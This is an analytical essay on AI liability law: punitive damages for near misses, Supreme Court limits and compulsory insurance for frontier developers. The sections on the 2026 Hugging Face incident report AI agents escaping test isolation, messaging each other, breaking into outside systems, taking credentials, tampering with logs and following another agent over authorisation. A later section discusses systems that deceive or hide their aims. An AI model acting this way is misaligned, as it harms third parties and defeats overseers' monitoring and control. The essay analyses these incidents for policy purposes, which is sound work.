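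Weil would rather remove the requirement, at least for these cases. He argues that compensation can be too small to deter a company for reasons unrelated to its state of mind, such as an uninsurable risk or victims who never sue. The main reply is that punitive damages express society's disapproval, and it seems wrong to condemn someone who did nothing blameworthy. This is a strong objection to calling the payments punitive but a weaker one to the payments themselves, since a carbon tax makes drivers pay without condemning them.

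Courts are unlikely to be persuaded. They have not adopted Polinsky and Shavell's approach in more than twenty-five years, and Weil, who calls those two much more prestigious than he is, told Filan not to expect judges to take his advice either. He still wants litigants to raise the argument, because one state's agreement would be valuable. A state legislature could also abolish the requirement by statute. But he concedes that legislatures' tort reforms almost always make it harder to sue, and that some state legislators he has spoken to fear the technology lobby. He hopes politicians will at some point seriously consider banning large training runs, which would make his proposal look mild. He was still presenting it in February 2026 (Harvard College, 2026).

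Trout objects that the change would affect all of tort law. Weil agrees that it would be odd to change the rule only for AI, but thinks the wider effects might be small, because regulation has already displaced tort suits in many other fields with catastrophic risks. He would be happy for the change to apply to private laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. If such a laboratory could not afford to insure itself, he thinks it probably should not be doing the work.

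### The Supreme Court's limits

A state that changes its tort law is still bound by the Due Process Clause of the US Constitution, which the Supreme Court has used to strike down large punitive awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), a man discovered that BMW had repainted the car he had bought as new. His loss was $4,000, and the Alabama courts allowed punitive damages of $2 million. The Supreme Court found this grossly excessive and told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio of punitive damages to the harm, and the official penalties for similar conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million of compensation, and added that few awards with a ratio above single digits would be constitutional.

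Weil's ratio of 405 to 1 is far outside that range. In 2026 a federal jury awarded an employee of a hospice company $5 million in punitive damages and $75,000 in compensation, a ratio of about 67 to 1. In Ohio Employer Law Blog's *When does $5,000,000 not equal $5,000,000?* (2026), an employment lawyer predicts that the award "will never last". Courts are used to working on the scale of another 2026 verdict, in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the design of their social media platforms and awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages (Longe, *A Bonanza for Lawyers, a Raw Deal For Teens*, 2026).

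The ratio alone might not invalidate the award. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme would have done millions of dollars of harm if it had worked. If a court could count potential harm this way, Weil's award would look quite modest, because it equals only the expected harm.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes that argument much harder. A jury had awarded $79.5 million to the widow of a smoker, perhaps partly because of what cigarettes had done to other people. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people who are not part of the case, and said that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. Weil's N is almost entirely potential harm to other people. Divided equally among eight billion people, $81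 billion is about $10 each, so a patient in the clinical trial could claim roughly $10 of potential harm to herself, not $810 million.

One of the Court's concerns was that a company can't defend itself against people who aren't in court. Philip Morris, for instance, might have shown that some of the other smokers knew the danger. A possible reply is that an AI developer has no such defence against individual victims of an extinction, so it loses nothing if a single case covers the risk to everyone. The Court's reasoning is also contested. Zubrzycki (2020) cites one scholar who set out to supply the theoretical defence he thought the decision lacked, and another who calls the Court's cases on the subject "an arc of incoherence". But a trial judge still has to follow the decisions, and N looks very much like what *Philip Morris* forbids.

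Weil puts more hope in legislation. Part of the Court's concern is that companies should have fair notice of how severely a state may punish them, and a statute announcing the rule in advance would provide it. He doesn't claim to be sure that this would be enough, and a statute may not resolve the objection to punishing companies for harm to people outside the case.

A legislature could avoid that second problem by letting the state sue for N as a civil penalty. The state represents everyone who was at risk, and it would keep the money. In the New Mexico case that Longe describes, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer protection laws. The Constitution forbids excessive fines too, so the penalty would still be limited, but this route seems more promising than having one injured patient collect damages for the risk to all of humanity.

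### Who should receive the money?

A patient with a $2 million injury has no obvious claim to $810 million, and an award that large might tempt people to provoke small accidents. Weil proposes that part of the money go to an AI safety fund, which legislatures would have to create. He admits that liability generally gives a developer too little reason to pay for safety research that its competitors can use for free, and the fund could help with this problem.

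Hanson's later note on the subject says that the victims should receive "not much more than D", but D is the whole award. He presumably meant H, the harm they suffered, since he wants the rest of the award to go to a more diffuse recipient.

Catherine Sharkey, a law professor, developed a general version of this idea before either of them. In *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003), she distinguishes punishing a defendant for what it did to one person from making it pay for the full harm it did to society. Only the second has much to do with N. In *Punitive Damages Transformed into Societal Damages* (2021), she describes funds that legislatures, courts or the parties to a settlement could set up to receive this second kind of money. She suggests that relabelling punitive damages as societal damages has far-reaching implications for two debates that matter to Weil's plan, over when an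 award is unconstitutionally excessive and whether an insurer may cover it. Several states, including California and New York, forbid insurance against punitive damages, so a developer there might be unable to insure against the payments that are supposed to make it careful.

Diverting the money to a fund gives the plaintiff a reason to settle for far less than the formula requires. Suppose a patient is about to win $810 million, of which she will keep $10 million and the fund will get the rest. If she accepts $20 million from the developer to drop the case, both of them are better off, but the fund gets nothing and the developer pays about a fortieth of what the formula requires. A statute could prevent this by letting the fund object to settlements or continue the suit alone. Letting the plaintiff keep most of the money would give her less reason to accept a low offer, but it would also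 bring back the windfall.

### Why not tax AI companies instead?

A government could also make developers pay for expected harm by charging them N when they release a system. Weil's proposal has much the same purpose. He describes liability as a "misalignment tax", which he hopes would exceed the "alignment tax", safety researchers' term for the extra money and time it takes to build a system that does what its makers intend.

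He prefers lawsuits because nobody can tell how dangerous a system is when its developer releases it, and he thinks people will have a better view of the danger after the system has done harm in a particular way. If officials could judge the danger beforehand, he says, they might as well decide whether to allow the release, although a tax could still be useful if they were unsure of the benefits.

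This advantage is smaller than it sounds. His formula uses the risk as it looked at the time of training or release, and he tells evaluators in his post not to change their probabilities because of the accident. A jury would therefore have to estimate the same number as a tax official, only later. Waiting still helps somewhat, because the accident shows evaluators where to look, a trial can force the company to hand over its records, and courts need to estimate N only for the systems that went wrong.

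A tax would be easier to collect than punitive damages. In the example with a 10% chance of a near miss, a developer with $200 billion could pay an $81 billion tax, but not the $810 billion award that would give it the same incentive. A tax would also raise no question about malice, and *Philip Morris* would not apply to it. Compulsory insurance would make Weil's scheme more like a tax, because the developer would pay a premium beforehand whether or not anything went wrong. Without insurance, a developer that doesn't expect a near miss has no reason to worry about either formula, but it would still have to pay a tax.

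## Whether near misses would be common and informative enough

Under both formulas, a developer pays only after a small accident, so punitive damages work only if compensable harms linked to a catastrophe are far more common than the catastrophe itself.

### How many near misses it takes

Weil argues that if there were 1,000 near misses for every uninsurable catastrophe, punitive damages could address harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. With only ten near misses, they would reach harms up to ten times that loss, and he doubts that this would make developers guard against the most extreme risks.

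The multiple comes from the limit on what a court can collect. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe and near misses are 1,000 times as likely, so the chance of a near miss is one in a thousand. If the developer or its insurer can pay at most $10 billion, the expected payment is $10 million. That equals the expected harm from a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, but it is less than the expected harm from a larger one.

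The table repeats the calculation for $10 billion, the $200 billion that a rich developer might pay out of its own funds, and the $1 trillion in Weil's law review paper. The last column is for extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, or $10 million a life.

| Most a court can collect after one near miss | Harm covered at 10 near misses per catastrophe | Harm covered at 1,000 per catastrophe | Near misses needed per extinction |
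|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $10 trillion | 8 million |
| $200 billion | $2 trillion | $200 trillion | 400,000 |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $1 quadrillion | 80,000 |

The scheme deters small risks of extinction much better than large ones. At $10 billion per near miss, it would need eight million near misses per extinction, but the number needed for one system depends on how dangerous that system is. A developer whose system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would have to expect eight near misses. If the chance were one in 100 million, an 8% chance of a single near miss would be enough. If it were one in a thousand, the developer would have to expect 8,000, and it would surely withdraw the system after the first few.

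Weil told Filan that he doesn't need thousands of near misses, only a high probability that a particular system will produce one before it produces a catastrophe. He added that, strictly speaking, none has to happen, because if a legislature announced the rule in advance, companies might try so hard to avoid the damages that they never paid any. Filan thought, and Weil agreed, that ten cases would still be much better than one, because some victims won't sue and a single jury may get the amount of damages wrong. Weil's argument also depends on developers expecting near misses, and founders who think their system is safe won't expect one, however likely it is.

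### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The OpenAI breaches of July 2026 began during a test of how well several models could find and exploit security weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that the company had meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to pass the test.

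Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with its public models. OpenAI later described a somewhat more serious incident, in which agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Nobody seems to have published a dollar estimate of the loss. Most of it was probably the cost of investigating and cleaning up, a kind of loss that Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law leaves with the victim.

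Hugging Face does not appear to have sued or received any money. OpenAI (2026) quoted its chief executive thanking the company for its collaboration, and gave Hugging Face special access to its models for defence. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of breaking California's computer crime law and relies on the state's ban on defendants blaming an AI's autonomy. Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) reports that the suit asks the court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

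A court could restrain OpenAI at the nonprofit's request. But punitive damages under Weil's formula depend on the plaintiff's own injury, and OpenAI's agents did not hack the nonprofit. Companies that work with AI labs may often prefer cooperation to litigation, and if nobody sues over a near miss, the developer pays nothing under either formula.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, and that a harmful software package from one model ran on 15 systems. None of the three organisations appears to have sued.

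Near misses therefore seem fairly common at the moment. Counting them cannot establish Weil's ratio of near misses to catastrophes, though, because no catastrophe has happened. Thirty near misses without a catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that near misses are at least about ten times as common. Supporting a ratio of 1,000 would take about 3,000 near misses without a catastrophe, and even then the record would come from older and weaker systems.

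### How close was it?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot" and says agents took dangerous actions "that no human directed". Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it for METR, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that it was "a major warning shot" and "might be the last one we get".

Some of the behaviour is what people worried about a loss of control would look for. Some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and gathered access and credentials that might help the group. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it, then went ahead when another agent told it to. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, counts about 1,200 agents involved and reports that they tried to tamper with logs.

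The agents were trying to pass a test, a much narrower goal than a takeover. They persisted even though many already had an answer that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

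Weil's elasticity, the link between preventing this harm and preventing a catastrophe, would depend here on the precaution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Dropping them would probably have prevented most of the trouble at almost no cost, but would do very little about a power-seeking system. Monitoring should do more, because it could also catch other kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In court, OpenAI's lawyers would presumably focus on the unsolved tasks, and the plaintiff's lawyers on the monitoring.

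A jury would also want to know what the agents would have done in other circumstances. METR lists this among the questions an inquiry into such an incident should answer, and says a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI by three people. OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, Fortune (2026) reports. A plaintiff who could demand documents might learn more, but she would need experts to interpret them.

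### Systems that hide their aims

Filan worried that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between for a court to punish. Weil answered that several kinds of dangerous system would still reveal themselves. One running a clinical trial might care only about the results and not about whether anyone discovered its misconduct afterwards. Another might try to seize power and fail. Even a patient and ambitious system has a reason to act early, because its developer may retrain it and change its aims while it waits. And if one system produced no near misses, a slightly different one might, so a developer deciding what to build would still have reason to fear liability.

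The July incident lends a little support to that last answer. Some agents on the same message board joined the attack, while others called it unethical and left. A plan that required every copy of a model to keep a secret might therefore be hard to carry out. But these agents were not waiting for a better moment, so the incident is weak evidence about a system that would wait.

Evidence about deception is also mixed. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made summary of a METR study, says that about 25 of 44 incidents of misaligned behaviour involved deception, and that five involved actions that could fool a user even on closer review. These figures cover only detected incidents. More capable systems will presumably be better at hiding such behaviour, so observed near misses may become rarer as the danger increases.

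Weil told Filan that he did not know how probable the different kinds of harm were, or whether some came without near misses, and that society would need other tools for any that did. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) says more bluntly that the mechanism "would not work" for such risks. His Noema essay suggests falling back on government approval before release, as for new drugs. Compulsory insurance is another possible fallback.

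### Fewer accidents, same danger

A developer that fears punitive damages might prevent small accidents without making its systems any safer. In the clinical trial, for example, it could add a filter that blocks manipulative messages to patients but leave the system itself just as manipulative. Weil in effect answers, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, that the formula would spread the same total punitive damages over fewer cases.

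That works only if the developer can pay the full award. The developer with $200 billion and a 10% chance of a near miss could not cover its $810 billion award, so it would pay $20 billion on average. If the filter halves the chance of a near miss, the award doubles to $1.62 trillion, but the developer can still pay only $200 billion. Its average payment falls to $10 billion, while the risk of extinction stays the same. Hanson's formula doesn't adjust for the chance of a near miss, so suppressing half of near misses would halve the expected payment even for a company with unlimited money.

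OpenAI has shown that the accident rate can change greatly without any change to the model. After July, it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of test, and found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public chatbot could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI should take this precaution, but a low accident rate under one set of instructions is weak evidence of what the model would do under another, or after someone had stolen it.

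### Keeping quiet

Near misses also have to become known. Ramakrishnan's worry that lawsuits discourage companies from investigating their own systems has some support in economic theory. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, models a product whose danger nobody can know until it has hurt some early customers. Under strict liability, the seller has a reason to test too much in secret, so that it can withdraw or repair a harmful product before the public notices. It also has a reason to test too little, because a whistle-blower might leak a bad result. Lee's model covers ordinary compensation, but punitive damages based on the risk of extinction would make a leaked result far more expensive.

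Hugging Face needed OpenAI's help to learn who was responsible for the July attack. It announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had broken in, and on 21 July OpenAI publicly admitted that the agents were its own. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had only just found this out, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. An investigator might have traced the attack anyway, but a developer facing an $81 billion award would have had a strong reason not to contact Hugging Face.

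OpenAI then published a long account of what went wrong, including the signs its staff had missed since May. About five weeks later the nonprofit sued, arguing that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The company's own post-mortem is very strong evidence for a plaintiff.

Weil points out in an article on the LawAI site that other policies also need estimates of the risk. Regulators and philanthropists would rely on the same disclosures, so a liability rule that led developers to disclose less would weaken the alternatives to liability as well.

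### Pausing without a judgment

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, on the latest models it intended to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company described the cost and delay to its research as significant. Anthropic wrote that month that it had paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. No court had ordered either company to pause.

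So developers sometimes respond to a near miss for reasons other than damages. OpenAI had an obvious reason, since its agents had also taken administrator control of one of its own research clusters. It may also have feared losing customers' trust or expected new regulation, and its staff may have been frightened. Possible lawsuits may have mattered too, and nobody outside the company can separate these motives. Still, the pauses are evidence against the idea that a developer will ignore a warning unless a court makes it pay.

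Near misses are much weaker evidence that developers take enough care beforehand, which is what liability is meant to encourage. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on others. OpenAI already monitored much of its other work but had not switched monitoring on for these tests. A company that expected to pay for the damage might have switched it on. OpenAI also decided for itself how long to pause and what would count as safe enough to resume, and a company further behind its competitors might have decided differently.

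OpenAI responded much more mildly to the earlier trouble. At the start of July, the agents' activity knocked out one of its internal services. The company repaired the service, tightened some controls and restarted the tests, and within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. The pause came only after an outside company had been hacked and had told the public. Tort law would not have applied to the earlier outage either, because it harmed only OpenAI.

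## Compulsory insurance and what insurers can control

A developer pays punitive damages only after an accident, and they deter only developers that expect an accident. If the law required liability insurance, even a founder who was sure his system was safe would have to pay for its risk beforehand, through a premium set by an insurer.

### How a mandate would work

An insurer promises to pay claims against a customer, up to a limit, in return for a fee called a premium. Underwriting is deciding whether to accept a customer, at what price and on what conditions. In 2024 Weil proposed requiring developers to carry liability insurance both to train advanced AI systems and to release them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil 2026) describes how this would work.

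The government would set the minimum cover a developer needs. This minimum would rise with a model's dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, which summarises a talk by Weil. A model that could help somebody make a weapon would need a larger policy than one that could not.

The developer would then look for an insurer, which would consider the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer planned to release the model. The insurer could hire outside specialists to help. It would set a premium and could impose conditions, such as better protection against theft. The policy would cover the whole company for a year rather than a single model. Ordinary updates would not affect the policy, but the insurer would reassess the company if it began a new frontier training run, published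 a model's weights or found abilities beyond those already tested. A developer that no insurer would accept could not legally train or release its system.

Weil says the government could run this scheme without expertise in AI, because it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay. That seems optimistic because, if the minimum depends on dangerous abilities, officials have to decide which abilities count and how much cover each requires. Developers would also have a reason to test less, since unmeasured abilities would not raise the requirement.

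### Developers who underrate the risk

Weil wants an insurance mandate partly because it would add a more cautious decision-maker. A founder who underrates the danger of his system can now go ahead on his own judgement. Under a mandate, he would have to persuade an insurer, which would lose money if he were wrong and would charge more if it couldn't tell how large the risk was.

The most successful developers may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) calls this a form of the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overvalued the prize.

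Suppose five companies could each build the same system and earn $60 million from it. The system's expected harm to strangers is $100 million. The companies estimate that harm at $40 million, $70 million, $100 million, $130 million and $160 million, so their average is correct. Even if every company expects to pay for the harm it does, the one that estimates $40 million will build the system. An insurer that charged that company $100 million for coverage would deter it.

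Insurers can suffer from the same curse. If five insurers made the same errors as the five companies, the developer would buy from the one charging $40 million and go ahead. Trout thinks insurers have learned to protect themselves by charging extra when a risk is uncertain. But he expects some to underprice AI cover to win customers in a new market, which is one reason he prefers a single specialist insurer.

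Optimistic founders also tend to buy too little insurance, so Trout thinks a voluntary market would miss the companies that most need an outside opinion.

### Moral hazard and control

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because customers have less reason to prevent harm that somebody else will pay for. This problem is known as moral hazard. In his 2025 framework, Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to control its customer outweigh the moral hazard.

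Suppose a developer with $1 billion has a 1% chance of doing $2 billion of harm, and monitoring its system would halve that chance for $3 million. Without insurance, monitoring reduces the developer's expected loss by 0.5% of $1 billion, or $5 million, so the developer pays for it. Now suppose the developer buys a $2 billion policy for $20 million from an insurer that can't tell whether the monitoring is on. The premium is the same either way, so the developer switches the monitoring off, which doubles the chance of an accident.

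The benefit of insurance depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer that can check whether the monitoring is on would charge $10 million with it and $20 million without it, ignoring the insurer's own costs and profit. The developer would then keep the monitoring on, even if it cost $8 million. Without insurance, the developer would have refused to pay that much, although the monitoring reduces expected harm by $10 million.

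Insurers have means of control besides price. They can refuse a customer, inspect its work, make it bear part of each loss, pay for safety research, or deny a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. An insurer covering the clinical trial in which an AI system manipulated patients could have required someone to read a sample of the system's messages. OpenAI's insurer could have required the company to monitor the tests from which its agents broke into Hugging Face.

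Trout thinks insurers can do the most about large, rare accidents that hurt strangers, because the market already pushes companies to prevent frequent injuries to their own customers.

An insurer can also reduce claims without reducing harm, for example by helping its customer hide evidence of carelessness. Trout thinks insurers would gain less from this under strict liability. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry would also have little reason to pay for research into better safeguards, because those safeguards might raise the standard of care that courts expect of all its customers.

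### Two kinds of mandate

Trout compares a mandate he thinks would achieve little with one he would support:

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small and frequent | Specific catastrophes |
| Required cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
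| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | Insurers may not exclude events such as biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure |
| Who may sell it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |

Trout expects that under the broad mandate, several insurers would compete, investigate little beforehand and wait for claims to learn what to charge. They could survive mispricing a $100 million policy, and each would have too many customers to study any of them closely.

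An insurer with a $2 billion policy and only a few customers would have to hire people who understood the systems and work out in advance how a disaster might happen. Trout hopes that the developers would set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. They would then have a reason to watch one another, and could lend the mutual engineers and share the results of safety research.

A captive is an insurance company that belongs to the company it insures. The largest developers would probably use one if the law allowed it, because it is cheaper than an outside insurer and asks fewer questions. But the parent's money would be at risk whether the parent or the captive paid a claim. A captive would therefore have no reason to correct a founder who underrates the danger, and it would do nothing to slow a race with competitors. A captive can, but need not, pass some of its risk to outside companies,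 which would then have a reason to ask questions. American aviation law lets airlines meet their insurance requirement by setting aside enough of their own money, according to SWK's *Insurance in Safety-Critical Industries*.

Trout would ban captives and require even the richest developers to buy cover from an outside insurer, mainly to get an independent judgment of the risk rather than to ensure that developers can pay.

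Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance. He disclosed this in the paper and said the company had not funded the research. He had also argued for a mandate in 2024, when he described himself as an independent researcher. The broad mandate he opposes would probably bring AIUC more customers at first, though any specialist insurer for frontier developers would need expertise like AIUC's. Two of the company's founders have since made the general case with him in Trout, Dattani and Kvist's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*.

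### Nuclear plants

Nuclear power is the most encouraging precedent. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, sells all the primary liability cover that nuclear plants in the United States must carry for harm beyond their sites. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and charges more when the engineers find problems.

Trout relies here on a 2022 dissertation by John Gudgel, who compared these surcharges with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. The surcharges correlated with both, so the insurers could distinguish better plants from worse ones. The correlation doesn't establish that the surcharges made any plant safer, because the regulator was inspecting the same plants. SWK puts the average premium in 2022 at about $1.3 million for a site with $450 million of cover, and a surcharge on a premium that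 small is unlikely to change how a utility runs a reactor.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants on behalf of the companies that run them, may have had more influence. Joseph Rees found it very effective in his 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*. When one utility ignored its warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

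Insurance helped improve nuclear safety because the industry's mutual insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. But the institute also depended on a regulator that could shut plants down, and on companies that knew an accident at one plant would damage them all. Trout recognises these conditions and suggests encouraging them in the AI industry. American AI developers currently have no comparable regulator, so the nuclear record is only weak evidence that insurers could control AI risk on their own.

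### Cars and fuel tanks

American car insurers have improved safety mainly through research. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash tests influence how manufacturers design cars. Trout notes that insurers tested cars long before the federal government did and lobbied for compulsory airbags. Weil points out that the institute also rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers care about this because they pay for injured pedestrians, though car buyers may not care much.

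The evidence on drivers themselves is mixed. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied how insurance and liability laws affect traffic deaths and found strong evidence of moral hazard. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman (2021) studied drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. According to Trout, these drivers were already safer than others and became about 30% safer once monitored.

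The two findings are compatible, since insurance can make drivers less careful while monitoring makes them more careful. Car insurers can quickly learn whether a measure works because they have millions of customers and frequent accidents. An insurer for frontier AI would have only a handful of customers and, hopefully, no catastrophes to learn from.

Pollution is a closer comparison because the harm falls mainly on strangers and can bankrupt the polluter. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's (2019) study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. Studies of underground storage tanks also found that insurance reduced leaks. By contrast, Shiyi Chen and colleagues (2022) found moral hazard in insurance for smaller, more frequent pollution. This pattern fits Trout's framework. But a storage tank is much easier to inspect than an AI model, and insurers already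 know how tanks fail.

### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the most discouraging precedent. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws lessons for AI from the history of policies that cover hacking and data breaches. It concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Insurers competed on price and coverage, set shallow security requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. They also paid ransoms to hackers, which may have helped finance further attacks.

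Trout also reports their findings that insurers mostly set premiums using facts that are easy to check, such as a company's size and industry, rather than the quality of its security, and that some insurers reduced their customers' liability by hiring lawyers who kept damaging information about breaches secret. This secrecy makes it harder for anyone to learn from the breaches.

The Tech Policy Press article *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives insurers more credit. It attributes the spread of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, partly to nervous insurers. Multi-factor authentication improves security, but an insurer can check for it with a single question. The measures that would make a frontier model safer are much harder to verify, and some don't exist yet.

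Trout replies that many of these failures came from the structure of the market. Cyber insurers had many customers, modest policies and competitors who could copy their advice, whereas his narrow mandate would create one insurer with a few large customers. This is a good answer to the failures that competition caused, but it doesn't address how quickly hacking methods change. AI also changes quickly, while reactors change slowly. The mandate also wouldn't give the insurer access to what the developers know. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, quoted by CSIS, warned in June 2026 that insurers can't properly evaluate models with restricted access and must "price uncertainty rather than risk". A mandate would have to make access to the model a condition of cover.

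### What insurers sold in 2026

Without a mandate, insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI. The Insurance Services Office, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine and W.R. Berkley are among the companies that have asked state regulators to approve exclusions. CSIS cites an April report that regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests. An insurer may choose not to use an approved exclusion, and AIG says it has no current plans to use one.

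Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI.

Many older policies still cover AI unintentionally, because they neither explicitly include nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent cover. AIUC, with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was of this kind. Whether such a policy pays can depend on wording that nobody wrote with AI in mind. For example, a policy that covers the acts of a "user", defined as an employee or contractor, may not cover an agent acting on its own.

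A few companies sell explicit AI cover. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer, with backing from the Lloyd's of London market, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, paying when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level. CFC added AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and Testudo covers lawsuits against businesses that use generative AI.

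Most of these policies are for businesses that use AI, and they cover risks such as false answers and regulatory breaches. The $2 billion Trout would require is forty times AIUC's limit and almost seven times the cover OpenAI reportedly had in 2025. No insurer would be ready to sell the policy if a government imposed his mandate now. If the mandate allowed insurers' usual exclusions, developers could comply with policies that paid nothing after a catastrophe.

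CSIS worries about the opposite problem, that businesses will stop using AI if they can't insure it. It wants public data on incidents, independent checks on AI systems and federal help with the largest losses. Those measures, particularly the data, would also help an insurer of frontier developers. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to collect such data too.

### Pricing a risk with no loss record

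Insurers usually price a risk from past claims. A car insurer knows roughly how many 19-year-old drivers will crash next year, but no comparable data exist for AI catastrophes. CSIS reports that the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, found in 2025 that generative AI failed three of the nine usual tests of whether a risk is insurable. The problems included the size of the largest possible loss and the fact that customers know far more about their systems than insurers do.

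Trout replies that insurers can model the causes of an accident instead of counting past accidents. To estimate the risk of a meltdown, an engineer might work out how often the main cooling system fails and how often the backup then fails too. If the main system fails once every 20 years and the backup fails in one out of 20 of those cases, the reactor would lose both about once every 400 years. Insurers use similar methods for hurricanes and terrorism.

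A 1981 study inferred from nuclear insurance premiums that insurers expected serious core damage about once in 400 reactor-years. The government's best-known estimate, in the Rasmussen Report of 1975, was once in 20,000 reactor-years. According to Trout, a 1992 analysis of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

The comparison is better evidence for insurers' estimates than for their causal models, because the Rasmussen Report was itself a detailed model of causes and was apparently much too optimistic. The insurers may have come closer because they added a margin for what they did not know. AI systems are even harder to model than reactors. An engineer can test a pump thousands of times, but an AI system's failures may not be independent, since a system that can get past its safeguards may also be able to deceive the people monitoring it.

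Weil sees this extra margin as an advantage. He argues that insurers don't need to know the exact probability, only a price at which they are willing to sell cover, and that they began selling cyber insurance while data on losses was still accumulating. They would charge more where the risk is unclear, a surcharge he calls a tax on "opacity and misalignment", and developers could lower their premiums by making their systems easier to inspect.

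A high premium doesn't reward safety unless the insurer can recognise it. Trout concedes that insurers may have to rely on crude measures, such as the scale of a company's operations. The premium would then discourage developers from building or releasing as much, but would do little to make each system safer. That would still be useful if competition is making developers release systems too quickly, and it would address the choice of how much to build or release, which Weil thinks negligence law ignores.

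Insurers do worst with dangers they haven't anticipated. Before 11 September 2001, they generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks that day cost them $32.5 billion. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers coped fairly well because their models included pandemics, but business-interruption insurers took heavy losses. Trout would therefore require an AI insurer to search systematically for new threats. Insurers have heard of AI catastrophe, but they may not have anticipated how it would happen.

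### What the premium leaves out

Even an insurer that knew every probability would ignore most of the harm from the worst disasters because, like the developer, it has no more to lose once the harm passes a certain size. Under a $2 billion policy, a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would add $2,000 to the expected claims, even if the insurer somehow had to pay the full limit. The expected harm would be $80 billion.

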